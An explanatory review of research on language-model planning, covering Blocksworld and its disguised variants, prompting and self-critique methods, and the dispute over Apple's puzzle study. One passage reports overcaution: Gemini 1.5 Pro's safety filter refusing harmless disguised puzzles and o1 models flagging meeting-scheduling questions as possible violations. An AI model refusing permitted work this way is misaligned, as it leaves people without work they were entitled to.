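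The reasoning in the prompt printed in the paper's appendix was written by hand and is not random. Five of the six examples move every block to the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. This is the universal algorithm from *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, with dead ends and restated states added. The Logistics prompt also demonstrates a method, which is to list the packages that must change cities and then deliver them one at a time.

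The two studies suggest that a model needed both a method and a way of keeping track of the state. In the Arizona State experiments, GPT-4 scored 7 percent with state notes but no method, and 51 percent with a method. In Sel and colleagues' experiments, it scored 45 percent with examples of search, and 84 percent when it also restated the states. The comparison is rough because the problems and notation differed. The Arizona State prompts spell out each fact separately, including which blocks are clear, while AoT+ describes a starting position as "D on A on C on B on table", which leaves the model much less to keep track of.

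### How fair were the comparisons?

Some of the methods that AoT+ beat were weaker than their names suggest. In Blocksworld, GPT-4's chain-of-thought answers averaged 67 tokens, roughly the length of a bare plan, so they apparently contained very little reasoning. Its AoT+ answers averaged 313 tokens.

The comparison between AoT+ and LLM-Modulo is harder to interpret. Sel and colleagues used the Arizona State group's code, but they did not state that both methods received the same problems. GPT-4's LLM-Modulo scores, 82 percent in Blocksworld and 70 percent in Logistics, are identical to those Valmeekam and colleagues reported in 2023 for problems GPT-4 had already failed. If Sel and colleagues reused the old figures or the old problems, LLM-Modulo was tested on a harder set of problems than AoT+.

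Claude's 19 percent with LLM-Modulo is also suspicious. The loop stops at the first correct plan, so it cannot score lower than a single attempt with the same opening prompt. Claude solved 43 percent with chain of thought, which suggests a fault in the opening prompt or in the software that extracted the plans. Sel and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that LLM-Modulo was tuned to GPT-4.

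An appendix reports two more baselines. GPT-4 scored 39 percent with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own plan, and 44 percent with Tree-Planner, which merges many sampled plans into a tree. Both methods used an example prompt in which one of the four sample plans wrongly begins by unstacking B from D, although B is on the table in that problem. The prompt for Self-Refine's criticism step also labels a valid plan invalid. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either method could work.

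The AoT+ paper reports no results for the disguised Mystery Blocksworld problems, even in its appendices. Its other two tests involve inferring rules from lists and from cause-and-effect observations.

### More examples

In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a simpler remedy. They filled the prompt with up to several hundred example problems and a classical planner's solutions, without any reasoning.

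On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 35 percent with one example to about 48 percent with 40, then levelled off or declined. GPT-4 Turbo's rose from almost zero to 43 percent with 200 examples. In Mini-Grid, where a robot finds its way through rooms using keys, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 77 percent with 400 examples.

Some of this improvement was probably just learning the expected format. GPT-4 Turbo scored near zero with one example, but with the Arizona State group's prompt it solved 49 percent of three-block problems and 23 percent of five-block ones, so the near-zero score understated its ability. Bohnet and colleagues found that prompts with one example needed careful wording, while prompts with many examples were more robust. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved when they replaced "My plan is as follows" with a request for the plan as plain text without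 formatting.

They also tested the Arizona State claim that examples must closely resemble the problem. Given 70 examples with three to seven blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 36 percent of problems with eight or nine blocks. It solved only 18 percent when the 70 examples also had eight or nine blocks, so the smaller examples worked better despite being less like the test problems.

Fine-tuning improved performance far more than adding examples to the prompt. Gemini 1.0 S, a small model, solved 12 percent of the three-to-seven-block problems with 70 examples and 96 percent after fine-tuning. The training set contained 25,500 problems, compared with the 800 that the Arizona State group had used for GPT-3. The fine-tuned model also solved 82 percent of problems with eight or nine blocks. These were larger than any it had trained on, so the result is hard to explain as retrieval from memory. But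 it solved only 34 percent of problems with 8 to 20 blocks.

The researchers listed renamed actions and objects among the things a planner should be able to cope with, but they did not test them.

### Planning backward

Some problems are easier to solve by working backward from the goal. If a bedroom is at the end of a long hallway, the last part of the route is obvious, while the first steps could lead anywhere. Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) tested whether GPT-4o could take advantage of this in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, using problems that included four-block Blocksworld.

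Asking GPT-4o for the steps in reverse order lowered its success rate. With up to six attempts per problem, and with GPT-4o checking its own plans, it solved 39.5 percent of problems working forward and 20.5 percent working backward. The researchers then had it swap the start and the goal, plan forward through the swapped problem, and reverse the result, so that putting yellow on red, for example, became unstacking yellow from red. The success rate was 34.5 percent with this method and 48.5 percent with a random mixture of original and swapped problems.

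The nine-point gain over planning forward is less than two standard errors, and it depended on having several attempts. With one attempt, GPT-4o solved 33 percent of the original problems and 21.5 percent of the swapped ones. Ren and colleagues attributed the difference to Blocksworld's goal descriptions. A goal may mention only two blocks, so after the swap the model must first invent a complete starting position.

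The mixture helped because it produced more varied plans. In one problem, GPT-4o repeatedly planned to move a block without unstacking it first, a mistake the swapped version avoided. But variety helps only if the model can tell good plans from bad ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved every plan it wrote and solved almost no problems. The study did not include a disguised domain.

### Can a model check its own plans?

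Earlier experiments had suggested that models could not reliably check their own answers. When Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own plans in 2023, its score rose somewhat, but it still accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans among its final answers. In Stechly and colleagues' self-verification study, which also covered arithmetic puzzles and graph colouring, self-criticism lowered scores in almost every domain, often because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. On disguised blocks problems, its score fell from 4 percent to zero.

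Google DeepMind returned to the question in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). The experiments mostly used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from October 2024, so a newer kind of model cannot explain the results. The model saw 16 solved examples and wrote a plan. A separate prompt then gave it the rules of the domain and told it to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write down the resulting state. If it found a fault, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. In a stronger version, the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote.

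| Problems | No criticism | Self-criticism | Self-criticism with voting | Criticism from a validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68 to 89.5 percent on the plain problems, and GPT-4o from 43 to 64. On a simpler set of Logistics problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 61 to 93 percent. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

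Most of the improvement came from the instructions for checking the plan. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, self-criticism raised Gemini's score from 56 to 79.5 percent. The score fell to 74 percent when the prompt left out the rules of the domain, and to 64 percent when it also left out the three numbered instructions. When the prompt only asked Gemini to verify the plan as a chain of thought, it scored 57.5 percent, barely above its score without self-criticism.

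Bohnet and colleagues also ran the older English prompts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where they barely helped, raising the score from 18.5 to 19.2 percent. Adding chain of thought to the prompts and switching from English to PDDL produced a rise from 39 to 65 percent. The negative findings therefore held for that way of asking for criticism, but the same model could do much better when told exactly how to check.

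### What happened on disguised problems

The DeepMind study's most important result is on the disguised problems, because none of the other methods had been shown to work on them. Given sixteen solved examples in PDDL, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22 percent of the disguised problems before any criticism. The same model had refused to answer the Arizona State group's English versions.

The disguise was slightly incomplete. In the printed version, the actions and facts have misleading names, but the blocks are still called b1, b2 and so on, and one variable is named "underob", which hints that one object goes under another. The English version has no such hint.

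Gemini scored 38 percent using self-criticism with voting, about the same as the 37 percent it scored with the validator. It could therefore judge disguised plans well enough to benefit as much from its own criticism as from a perfect judge's. The remaining failures occurred because it could not produce a correct plan in ten rounds, even with accurate criticism.

Another remedy is to ask the model to first translate a disguised problem into ordinary terms, which has worked better for reasoning models than it did for GPT-4. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that this simple suggestion raised success rates on a disguised Blocksworld domain from 40 to 64 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 33 to 55 percent for DeepSeek-R1, even though both models were already producing long reasoning.

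### Does the prompt do the planning?

The methods differ greatly in how much of the solution a person put into the prompt. The scores below come from different sets of problems, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | What the prompt supplied | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking prompt | a complete method for one type of problem | GPT-4 | 3.8% | 59.3% |
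| Universal algorithm | a complete method for Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 3.8% | 51.3% |
| AoT+ | examples of search, restated states and, as printed, a method | GPT-4 | 35% | 82% |
| Many examples | a planner's solutions, without reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 48% |
| Original and swapped problems | instructions for reversing a problem | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 48.5% |
| Self-criticism with voting | the rules and instructions for checking | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 89.3% |

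The Arizona State group's objection is persuasive for the stacking prompt. Anyone who knows the method can find a valid Blocksworld plan without search, so writing the method into the prompt removes the hard part. Stechly and colleagues added that this work does not carry over to other domains. Each domain needs a new method, and many have no simple one. A system is not much use as a planner if an expert must solve each class of problem in advance.

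They also objected to how their critics argued. When a model fails, people say that a competent prompt engineer would have written the prompt differently, but the main sign of a competent prompt is that the model succeeds. Used this way, the defence can excuse any failure. The objection is fair, but it applies less to prompts that work across several domains without adjustment, as the DeepMind checking instructions did.

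Sel and colleagues argued instead that models have planning abilities that the right examples activate. Their best evidence is that larger models did much better with the same prompt. With AoT+, LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 77 percent of the Blocksworld problems, the 70B version 52 percent and the 8B version only 5 percent. The prompt evidently did not contain the answers, and a model needed considerable ability to use it. That ability might still be skill at following a procedure rather than finding one. Testing AoT+ with examples that restate the states but suggest no method would help distinguish the two. The paper describes its random trajectories in roughly those terms, but the printed prompt does not match that description.

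The objection is hardest to apply to self-criticism. The prompt contains the rules of the domain, which any planner needs, and instructions for checking an action, which a conventional validator also follows. Nothing in the checking prompt suggests which block to move. The 16 examples show correct plans, but the prompt for the 49.8 percent baseline also included them. Most of the gain from 49.8 to 89.3 percent must therefore have come from the model's own checking and revising, along with the extra computation. However, a person had to tell Gemini how to check each action in order, and those instructions added about 17 points in the tests with three to seven blocks.

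Later models need less of this help. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and rebuilding from there. People had to write this method into the prompts for GPT-4.

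## Did disguising the words make the test unfair?

The disguise added difficulties that have little to do with planning, such as ungrammatical sentences and long strings to copy. But standard language models still failed when researchers removed these difficulties one at a time, so no single one explains the low scores. The biggest gap in the evidence is that there appears to be no published human score for the disguised problems. Researchers tested people only on the plain ones.

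### The objection

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a June 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether language models can reason carefully in unfamiliar situations. Its author called the failures on disguised Blocksworld the strongest evidence that larger models would not overcome their difficulties with reasoning. In a footnote, however, the author complained that the Arizona State group's disguised wording, such as "pain object" and "feast object b from object c", goes against English usage, which is what a language model knows best. The author added that people would find the random version, which includes the goal "object c 4dmf1cmtyxgsp94g object b", almost incomprehensible.

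One commenter similarly accused Kambhampati of rigging tests against the models, citing a puzzle he had given to the *New York Times* as an example of a failure. The commenter found the wording needlessly hard to parse, rewrote it, and got a correct answer from Claude 3 Opus. Another commenter then reported that the same model could solve the original version. These were informal trials of a single puzzle, so they are weak evidence about either the wording or the model.

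A commenter in the thread also proposed repeating the experiment with a disguise that follows ordinary English grammar, such as "object A is restless" instead of "province object A". The commenter thought it plausible that models would do much better, and also plausible that they wouldn't. It is unclear whether anyone ran this exact test.

The post's author later became more optimistic about the models for a different reason. The reasoning model o1-preview had solved about half of the problems in the original, ungrammatical disguise. So at least one language model could read the disguised problems well enough to plan, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 could.

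### What makes a difficulty unfair?

Psychologists have the same problem when they test children. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, confusing wording can make a child fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use the term "auxiliary task demands" for features of a test that make it harder but are unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems changes the auxiliary demands but not the arithmetic.

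Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). For instance, asking a model which of two sentences is more grammatical is more demanding than checking which one it assigns a higher probability. The more demanding method generally produced lower scores, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. This link was statistically significant for three of the four abilities they tested. In two of the tests, they also followed OLMo 7B through its training, and the gap narrowed as training went on.

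If disguising the words adds a difficulty unrelated to planning, stronger models should lose a smaller share of their score to it. Later models do, but that might also be because they had become better at planning, so the pattern doesn't settle whether the test was unfair.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, offer a more useful criterion. A demand is genuine if it lowers performance, and it is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. They also complain that researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded for the wrong reasons but seldom consider that it may have failed for the wrong reasons. Mystery Blocksworld is a good example of the suspicion about success.

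Millière and Rathkopf discuss a similar dispute about analogies between strings of letters. Language models had matched people on these puzzles, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly. People must also count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, so they may find the counting much easier.

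### Which part of the disguise caused the failures?

Valmeekam and colleagues defend the disguise on the grounds that it makes no difference to standard planning software. But that software doesn't read the English descriptions, so familiar words never helped it.

*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) treats Mystery Blocksworld as a control for memorization and compares it to a "wug test". In the original 1958 test, children saw a picture of an invented creature called a wug and had to supply the plural. A child who says "wugs" must be applying a rule, since she has never heard the word. The comparison supports using unfamiliar words, but it also supports the complaint on LessWrong, because the wug test puts its invented word into a normal English sentence.

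Existing results allow a rough check on each suspected cause. If bad grammar were the main problem, GPT-4 should have done much better on the disguised problems in PDDL, which has no English grammar to break, but it did about as badly. PDDL also lowered its scores on the plain problems, so it is more informative to compare the disguised score as a share of the plain score. With one example, that share was 23 percent in PDDL and 13 percent in English. Bad grammar may have lowered the English scores somewhat, but most of the loss remained without it.

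Misleading meanings can't be the main cause either. When given an example, GPT-4 solved only 12 of the problems that used random strings, which have no meaning, compared with 26 of those that used misleading words. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so the English words may even have helped slightly.

Random strings create a different problem because a model must process each one as fragments and copy it exactly. Stein and colleagues' generic names, such as "action1", avoid both problems, yet GPT-4o solved nothing with them when it could not write out its reasoning.

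None of these tests combined grammatical sentences, short neutral names and room to reason. GPT-4 may have been able to handle any one of the difficulties but not several at once. The natural disguise proposed on LessWrong would have been a good way to test this.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

Valmeekam and colleagues printed GPT-4's answers to the same problem in plain and disguised form, which shows the errors in more detail. The problem starts with two stacks, A on B and D on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The planner must first unstack D from C and put D down.

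With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 found a valid plan in the plain version but failed in both disguised versions. In each disguised version, it correctly moved A to the table and then tried to pick D up from the table, although D was on top of C. The random-string answer contained no copying errors and had the right four types of action in the right order, but it applied them to the wrong objects. The solved example used the same four types of action in the same order, so GPT-4 may have copied the pattern without working out which object had to move first.

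The chain-of-thought answer contains the clearest mistake. GPT-4 correctly copied out the starting facts, which did not include "planet object d", the disguised form of "D is on the table". It then chose "attack object d" and listed "planet object d" as a satisfied precondition. A few lines later it put D on A but still recorded A as clear, and at the end it stacked C on A as well.

These errors are hard to blame on grammar. GPT-4 had to check whether a short phrase appeared in a list it had just written, and later to delete a fact as the rules required. Checking preconditions and updating the state are part of planning, so by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion this demand is not auxiliary, though the objectors could call it bookkeeping. Familiar words do make the bookkeeping easier, since nobody needs a rule to know that unstacking a block means taking it off another block. A single problem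 is also a small sample, and the printed answers may not be typical.

### Faults unrelated to planning

The first of two other faults unrelated to planning was Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal to answer the disguised problems. The output that Valmeekam and colleagues printed shows that a safety filter stopped the response. The filter rated the probability of dangerous content as medium and that of its other three categories as negligible. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered it. Gemini later solved some of the disguised problems in PDDL, which confirms that the refusal did not reflect its planning ability.

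Ordinary wording can also trigger such a refusal. In later tests reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview and o1-mini refused to answer questions about scheduling meetings and flagged them as possible violations of the terms of use.

The second fault is in the printed prompt for the verifier-feedback experiment on disguised problems. The rule for "overcome", which means stacking one block on another, makes "pain object" both true and false. It should make "province object" true, so that the stacked block counts as clear. If the whole experiment used this prompt, GPT-4 worked from contradictory rules, and the score of 5 out of 50 is unreliable.

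But the error doesn't excuse the failure in the printed example, because the four-action solution works even under the faulty rule. GPT-4 produced six invalid plans and then, for the rest of the 15 rounds, answered that the problem was impossible.

### The translation hint

Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State answered the fairness objection most directly by telling GPT-4 what the disguised words meant. They reasoned that language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and that GPT-4 could solve about a third of the plain problems. If it could combine the two skills, knowing the meanings should remove most of the gap between its plain and disguised scores.

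The prompt gave the usual disguised rules, then suggested thinking of the objects as lettered blocks to be stacked with one hand. It explained every term in the language of blocks. GPT-4 could work in ordinary language but had to answer in the disguised terms. It solved 10 percent of the problems.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-4 failed only because it did not understand the words. But GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it, and translate the answer back. If it planned as well here as on the plain problems, where it scored 35 percent without an example, a final score of 10 percent means that both translations succeeded only about 29 percent of the time (0.10 / 0.35). That rate would be surprisingly low if GPT-4 wrote the translations out, but less surprising if it had to do them without writing anything down.

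The paper doesn't make clear which of these happened. It prints the rules and the hint, but not the question that followed. If that was the group's standard question for prompts without an example, it asked for the actions alone, which would have left GPT-4 no room to write out a translation. The hint was optional, and the paper doesn't say how often GPT-4 followed it, how many problems GPT-4 received, or whether the prompt included a solved example. Valmeekam and colleagues called the improvement very small. It is small compared with the 9 percent GPT-4 had scored with chain of thought, though GPT-4 had solved only 1 problem in 600 with no example, and the improvement over that is large.

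A better experiment would have scored translation and planning separately. GPT-4 could first have translated the problem in writing and then solved its own translation, and a program could have converted the plan back. This would have shown whether GPT-4 misread the problem or failed to solve it. The published result shows that GPT-4 was bad at combining translation with planning under one prompt, which is a weakness but not the same as being unable to plan.

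### Were people and models tested alike?

The human score of 39 valid plans out of 50 comes from the plain problems. The participants worked online, and Valmeekam and colleagues paid them a bonus for a valid plan and recommended pen and paper. They first wrote a plan in their own words and then picked the closest actions from a list, so odd wording could not make a correct plan count as invalid.

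A second study in the 2023 paper produced nearly the same result, with 39 of 49 unassisted people finding a valid plan. Another 48 people saw GPT-4's suggestions, and 33 of them succeeded, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 21 people who failed in the two unassisted groups failed because their plans contained an illegal action, the same kind of error GPT-4 made in the answers above.

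GPT-4's ordinary prompts, by contrast, left no room for notes. Millière and Rathkopf use the example of pen and paper to show how a test can hide an ability, since a student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it right away on paper. The chain-of-thought prompt gave GPT-4 something like scratch paper, but its score on the plain problems was still less than half the human score.

Small differences of this kind have reversed a comparison before. Earlier researchers had found that people were better than language models at handling nested sentences, in which one clause sits inside another. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, noticed that the people had done 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received no examples. With no prompt, the model Chinchilla did worse than chance in two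 difficult conditions. With two example sentences in the prompt, it made fewer errors than people in every condition. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have been close to guessing when they first saw the hardest sentences. The comparison still wasn't exact, because the people read Italian and the models read English.

The Arizona State comparison was fairer than that one from the start because both people and GPT-4 received the rules and one example. Even with the example, GPT-4 solved less than 5 percent of the disguised problems, so equal instructions made much less difference here than in Lampinen's study.

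The group also tried to be fair in its choice of notation, reporting scores for English prompts because standard models generally did better with them than with PDDL. It was less consistent in how it read the answers. Earlier models had to put their plans in the required format themselves, but o1-preview often ignored formatting instructions, so the group used GPT-4o mini to convert o1-preview's answers into PDDL. This was a sensible way to test o1-preview, but part of the difference between old and new models could come from the more lenient reading.

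### What a fair comparison would need

The most important missing experiment is to give the disguised problems to people. The Arizona State group argued that real reasoning should still work when the names change. If 39 of 50 people solved the plain version but only 5 of 50 solved the disguised one, the same argument would imply that people can't reason either, and we would have to reject it. If 35 of 50 solved the disguised version, the argument would be much stronger.

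It is hard to guess how well people would do. The random strings look hopeless at first, but a patient person could replace each one with a single letter and treat the problem as a logic puzzle. Some people would notice that the rules describe stacking. The bonus matters because others would give up.

A comparison with people also has to account for human mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. On plain Blocksworld, the right standard is therefore the human score of about 78 percent, not the 100 percent that planning software achieves.

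A fair study would give people and models the same problems, rules, examples and chance to write notes, and would grade their answers equally leniently. At least one disguise would use grammatical sentences and short, neutral names. Before asking for a plan, the study would check whether each participant could identify which facts were true and which actions were legal. Only failures by participants who passed this check would reveal much about the ability to search for a plan, because the vocabulary could no longer explain them.

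## Do long plans fail through poor planning or through accumulated errors?

Language models also do worse as plans get longer, even when every word in the problem is familiar. They may be bad at choosing the steps, or they may choose well but make occasional mistakes, which are more likely to occur in a longer plan. Accumulated errors explain much of the failure on puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, which takes many easy moves, but they don't explain why some models went wrong within four moves on a river-crossing puzzle.

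### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the plan, then a plan of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly this number shrinks. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player moves one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on the third peg. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution.

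| Disks | Moves | Success if *p* = 0.99 | Success if *p* = 0.999 | Success if *p* = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that makes one mistake per 100 moves would usually solve the puzzle with five disks and rarely with eight. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the error rate is the same throughout.

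Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the length *H* at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50 percent, *H* is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 steps when *p* is 0.999. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore look like a large improvement in planning.

The formula makes testable predictions. Doubling the length of a task should square the success rate, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out. The first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in a large puzzle as in a very large one. But the formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake and that one mistake doesn't lead to others.

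Sinha and colleagues tested the last assumption with a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so *p* was not constant. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more new mistakes the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger standard models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

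The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. Even very large standard models could do no more than six when they had to answer immediately. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error per 10,000 steps. Additions are easier than moves in a plan because their order doesn't matter. Still, more recent models than o1, whose accuracy fell on larger Blocksworld problems, have written valid plans of hundreds of steps, which would be unlikely with one error per 100 steps.

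Real results can also be better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) links separate tasks into long chains, and a model carries out each task by calling other software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the tasks on their own. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 35 percent of the 20-task chains, but it passed 72.7 percent. Part of the gap arose because the grading did not check everything in the earlier tasks of a chain.

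### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known dispute about long plans began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could enlarge a little at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, as above.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers swap sides on a one-row board with one empty space. They can only move forward, by sliding or by jumping over one checker of the other color.
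- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The blocks start in two stacks, and the goal is a single stack that alternates between them.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero as the puzzles grew. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of the eight-disk Hanoi puzzles and almost none with nine disks. Compared with the reasoning models, standard versions of the same models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles and worse on medium ones, and they also failed on large ones.

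The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models began to fail. Then they wrote less, although they were well below their output limit. Accumulated errors alone don't explain this, since random errors would not make a model shorten its reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt: move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the others on top of it, using the same procedure for the smaller stacks. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected an improvement because following a method should take less work than finding one. They concluded that the models had trouble both finding logical steps and carrying them out.

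Sinha and colleagues agree that models make errors in carrying out plans, but see no evidence of poor planning. The models make many correct moves at the start of the Tower of Hanoi, so the researchers think the models already have the method. If so, giving them the method again would make no difference.

To answer this kind of objection, Apple's researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less famous, and again found no benefit from including an algorithm in the prompt. But that algorithm is an exhaustive search, which tries every possible move and goes back after a dead end, with nothing to indicate which move is right. A model following it would still have to do the whole search, so this test doesn't separate finding a plan from carrying one out.

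### Which objections held?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the first well-known reply, a short comment that Lawsen credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. It objected that the puzzles required very long answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks fits within Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens, but one for 13 does not. Lawsen also cited a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long."

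The token-limit objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Apple's researchers removed those with more than 12 disks from a revised version of the paper. It doesn't explain the failures with eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models ended their answers early without being cut off. Stopping early would by itself leave a correct but unfinished list, but Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

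The objection about River Crossing was right. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple had counted every such case as a failure. The revised paper leaves these cases out. Apple replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of the list of 32,767 moves. Accuracy was very high, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could clearly produce the method, but this is weak evidence about their planning, because programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online, and a model may have remembered one. Shojaee and colleagues made a similar point when they defended their decision not to allow tools.

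Running code also helps models with other long problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models solved about 1 percent of its deepest reasoning problems without tools and 88 percent when they could write and run code.

A smaller objection was that Apple, in the Blocks World prompt Lawsen quotes, asked for the shortest possible plan, although the simulator accepted any valid one. A program can easily find a valid plan, but finding the shortest is much harder, so models that followed the instruction were attempting a harder problem than the one Apple graded.

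### Where the models went wrong

Answer length does not seem to fully explain these failures, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed when asked for only a few moves at a time. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi. After each group of moves, a new prompt gave the model the current position and asked for the next group. Gemini failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

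The first experiment is evidence against output limits as the main cause, but accumulated errors could still explain the failures because a mistake in any group of moves ended the attempt.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed more of the bookkeeping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time, and a simulator showed them the new position and blocked illegal moves. Any legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone, so one wrong move could no longer ruin an attempt. Yet both models failed on smaller puzzles than they did when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40 percent of the time.

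This looks more like bad choices than accumulated slips. Self-conditioning may have contributed, since the prompt contained all the earlier moves, including the useless ones. The study was also small, with only two standard models and one run of each test.

If a model typically makes its first error around move 50 and its error rate is constant, that rate is about 2 percent per move. At that rate, it would solve the 31-move puzzle with five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. So the error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle, which the simple formula doesn't allow for.

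Shojaee and colleagues thought it strange that a model could get past move 100 with 10 disks but fail before move 50 with 12. Single runs like these are weak evidence, because even with a constant error rate, the first mistake comes early in some runs and very late in others.

They also tested for accumulated errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. The model still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling was not the cause. But a model's most likely token is sometimes wrong, so small systematic errors could still add up without random sampling.

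*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this question with a better design, keeping the puzzle at 10 disks and varying only the number of moves the language model had to write. It also shuffled the disks' labels so a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy fell as the list of moves grew longer, and the decline fitted a model of many small random errors. This is good evidence for accumulated errors in the Tower of Hanoi, though a close fit doesn't exclude other causes.

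Failures in River Crossing are harder to explain by the accumulation of small errors. In Apple's three-pair puzzle, models typically made an illegal move by about the fourth crossing. That would require an error rate of roughly one in four, which is not small. A simpler explanation is that the models could not handle the rules about who may be with whom.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found an even clearer contrast within this puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, even though that solution is many times shorter. The large puzzle can be solved by repeating an easy routine in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The small one has few valid solutions and no routine like this. Gemini could carry out a long plan when the next step was obvious, but had trouble when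 it needed to search.

### A million moves without an error

If language models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because errors accumulate, they should succeed when each error is corrected as it occurs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model.

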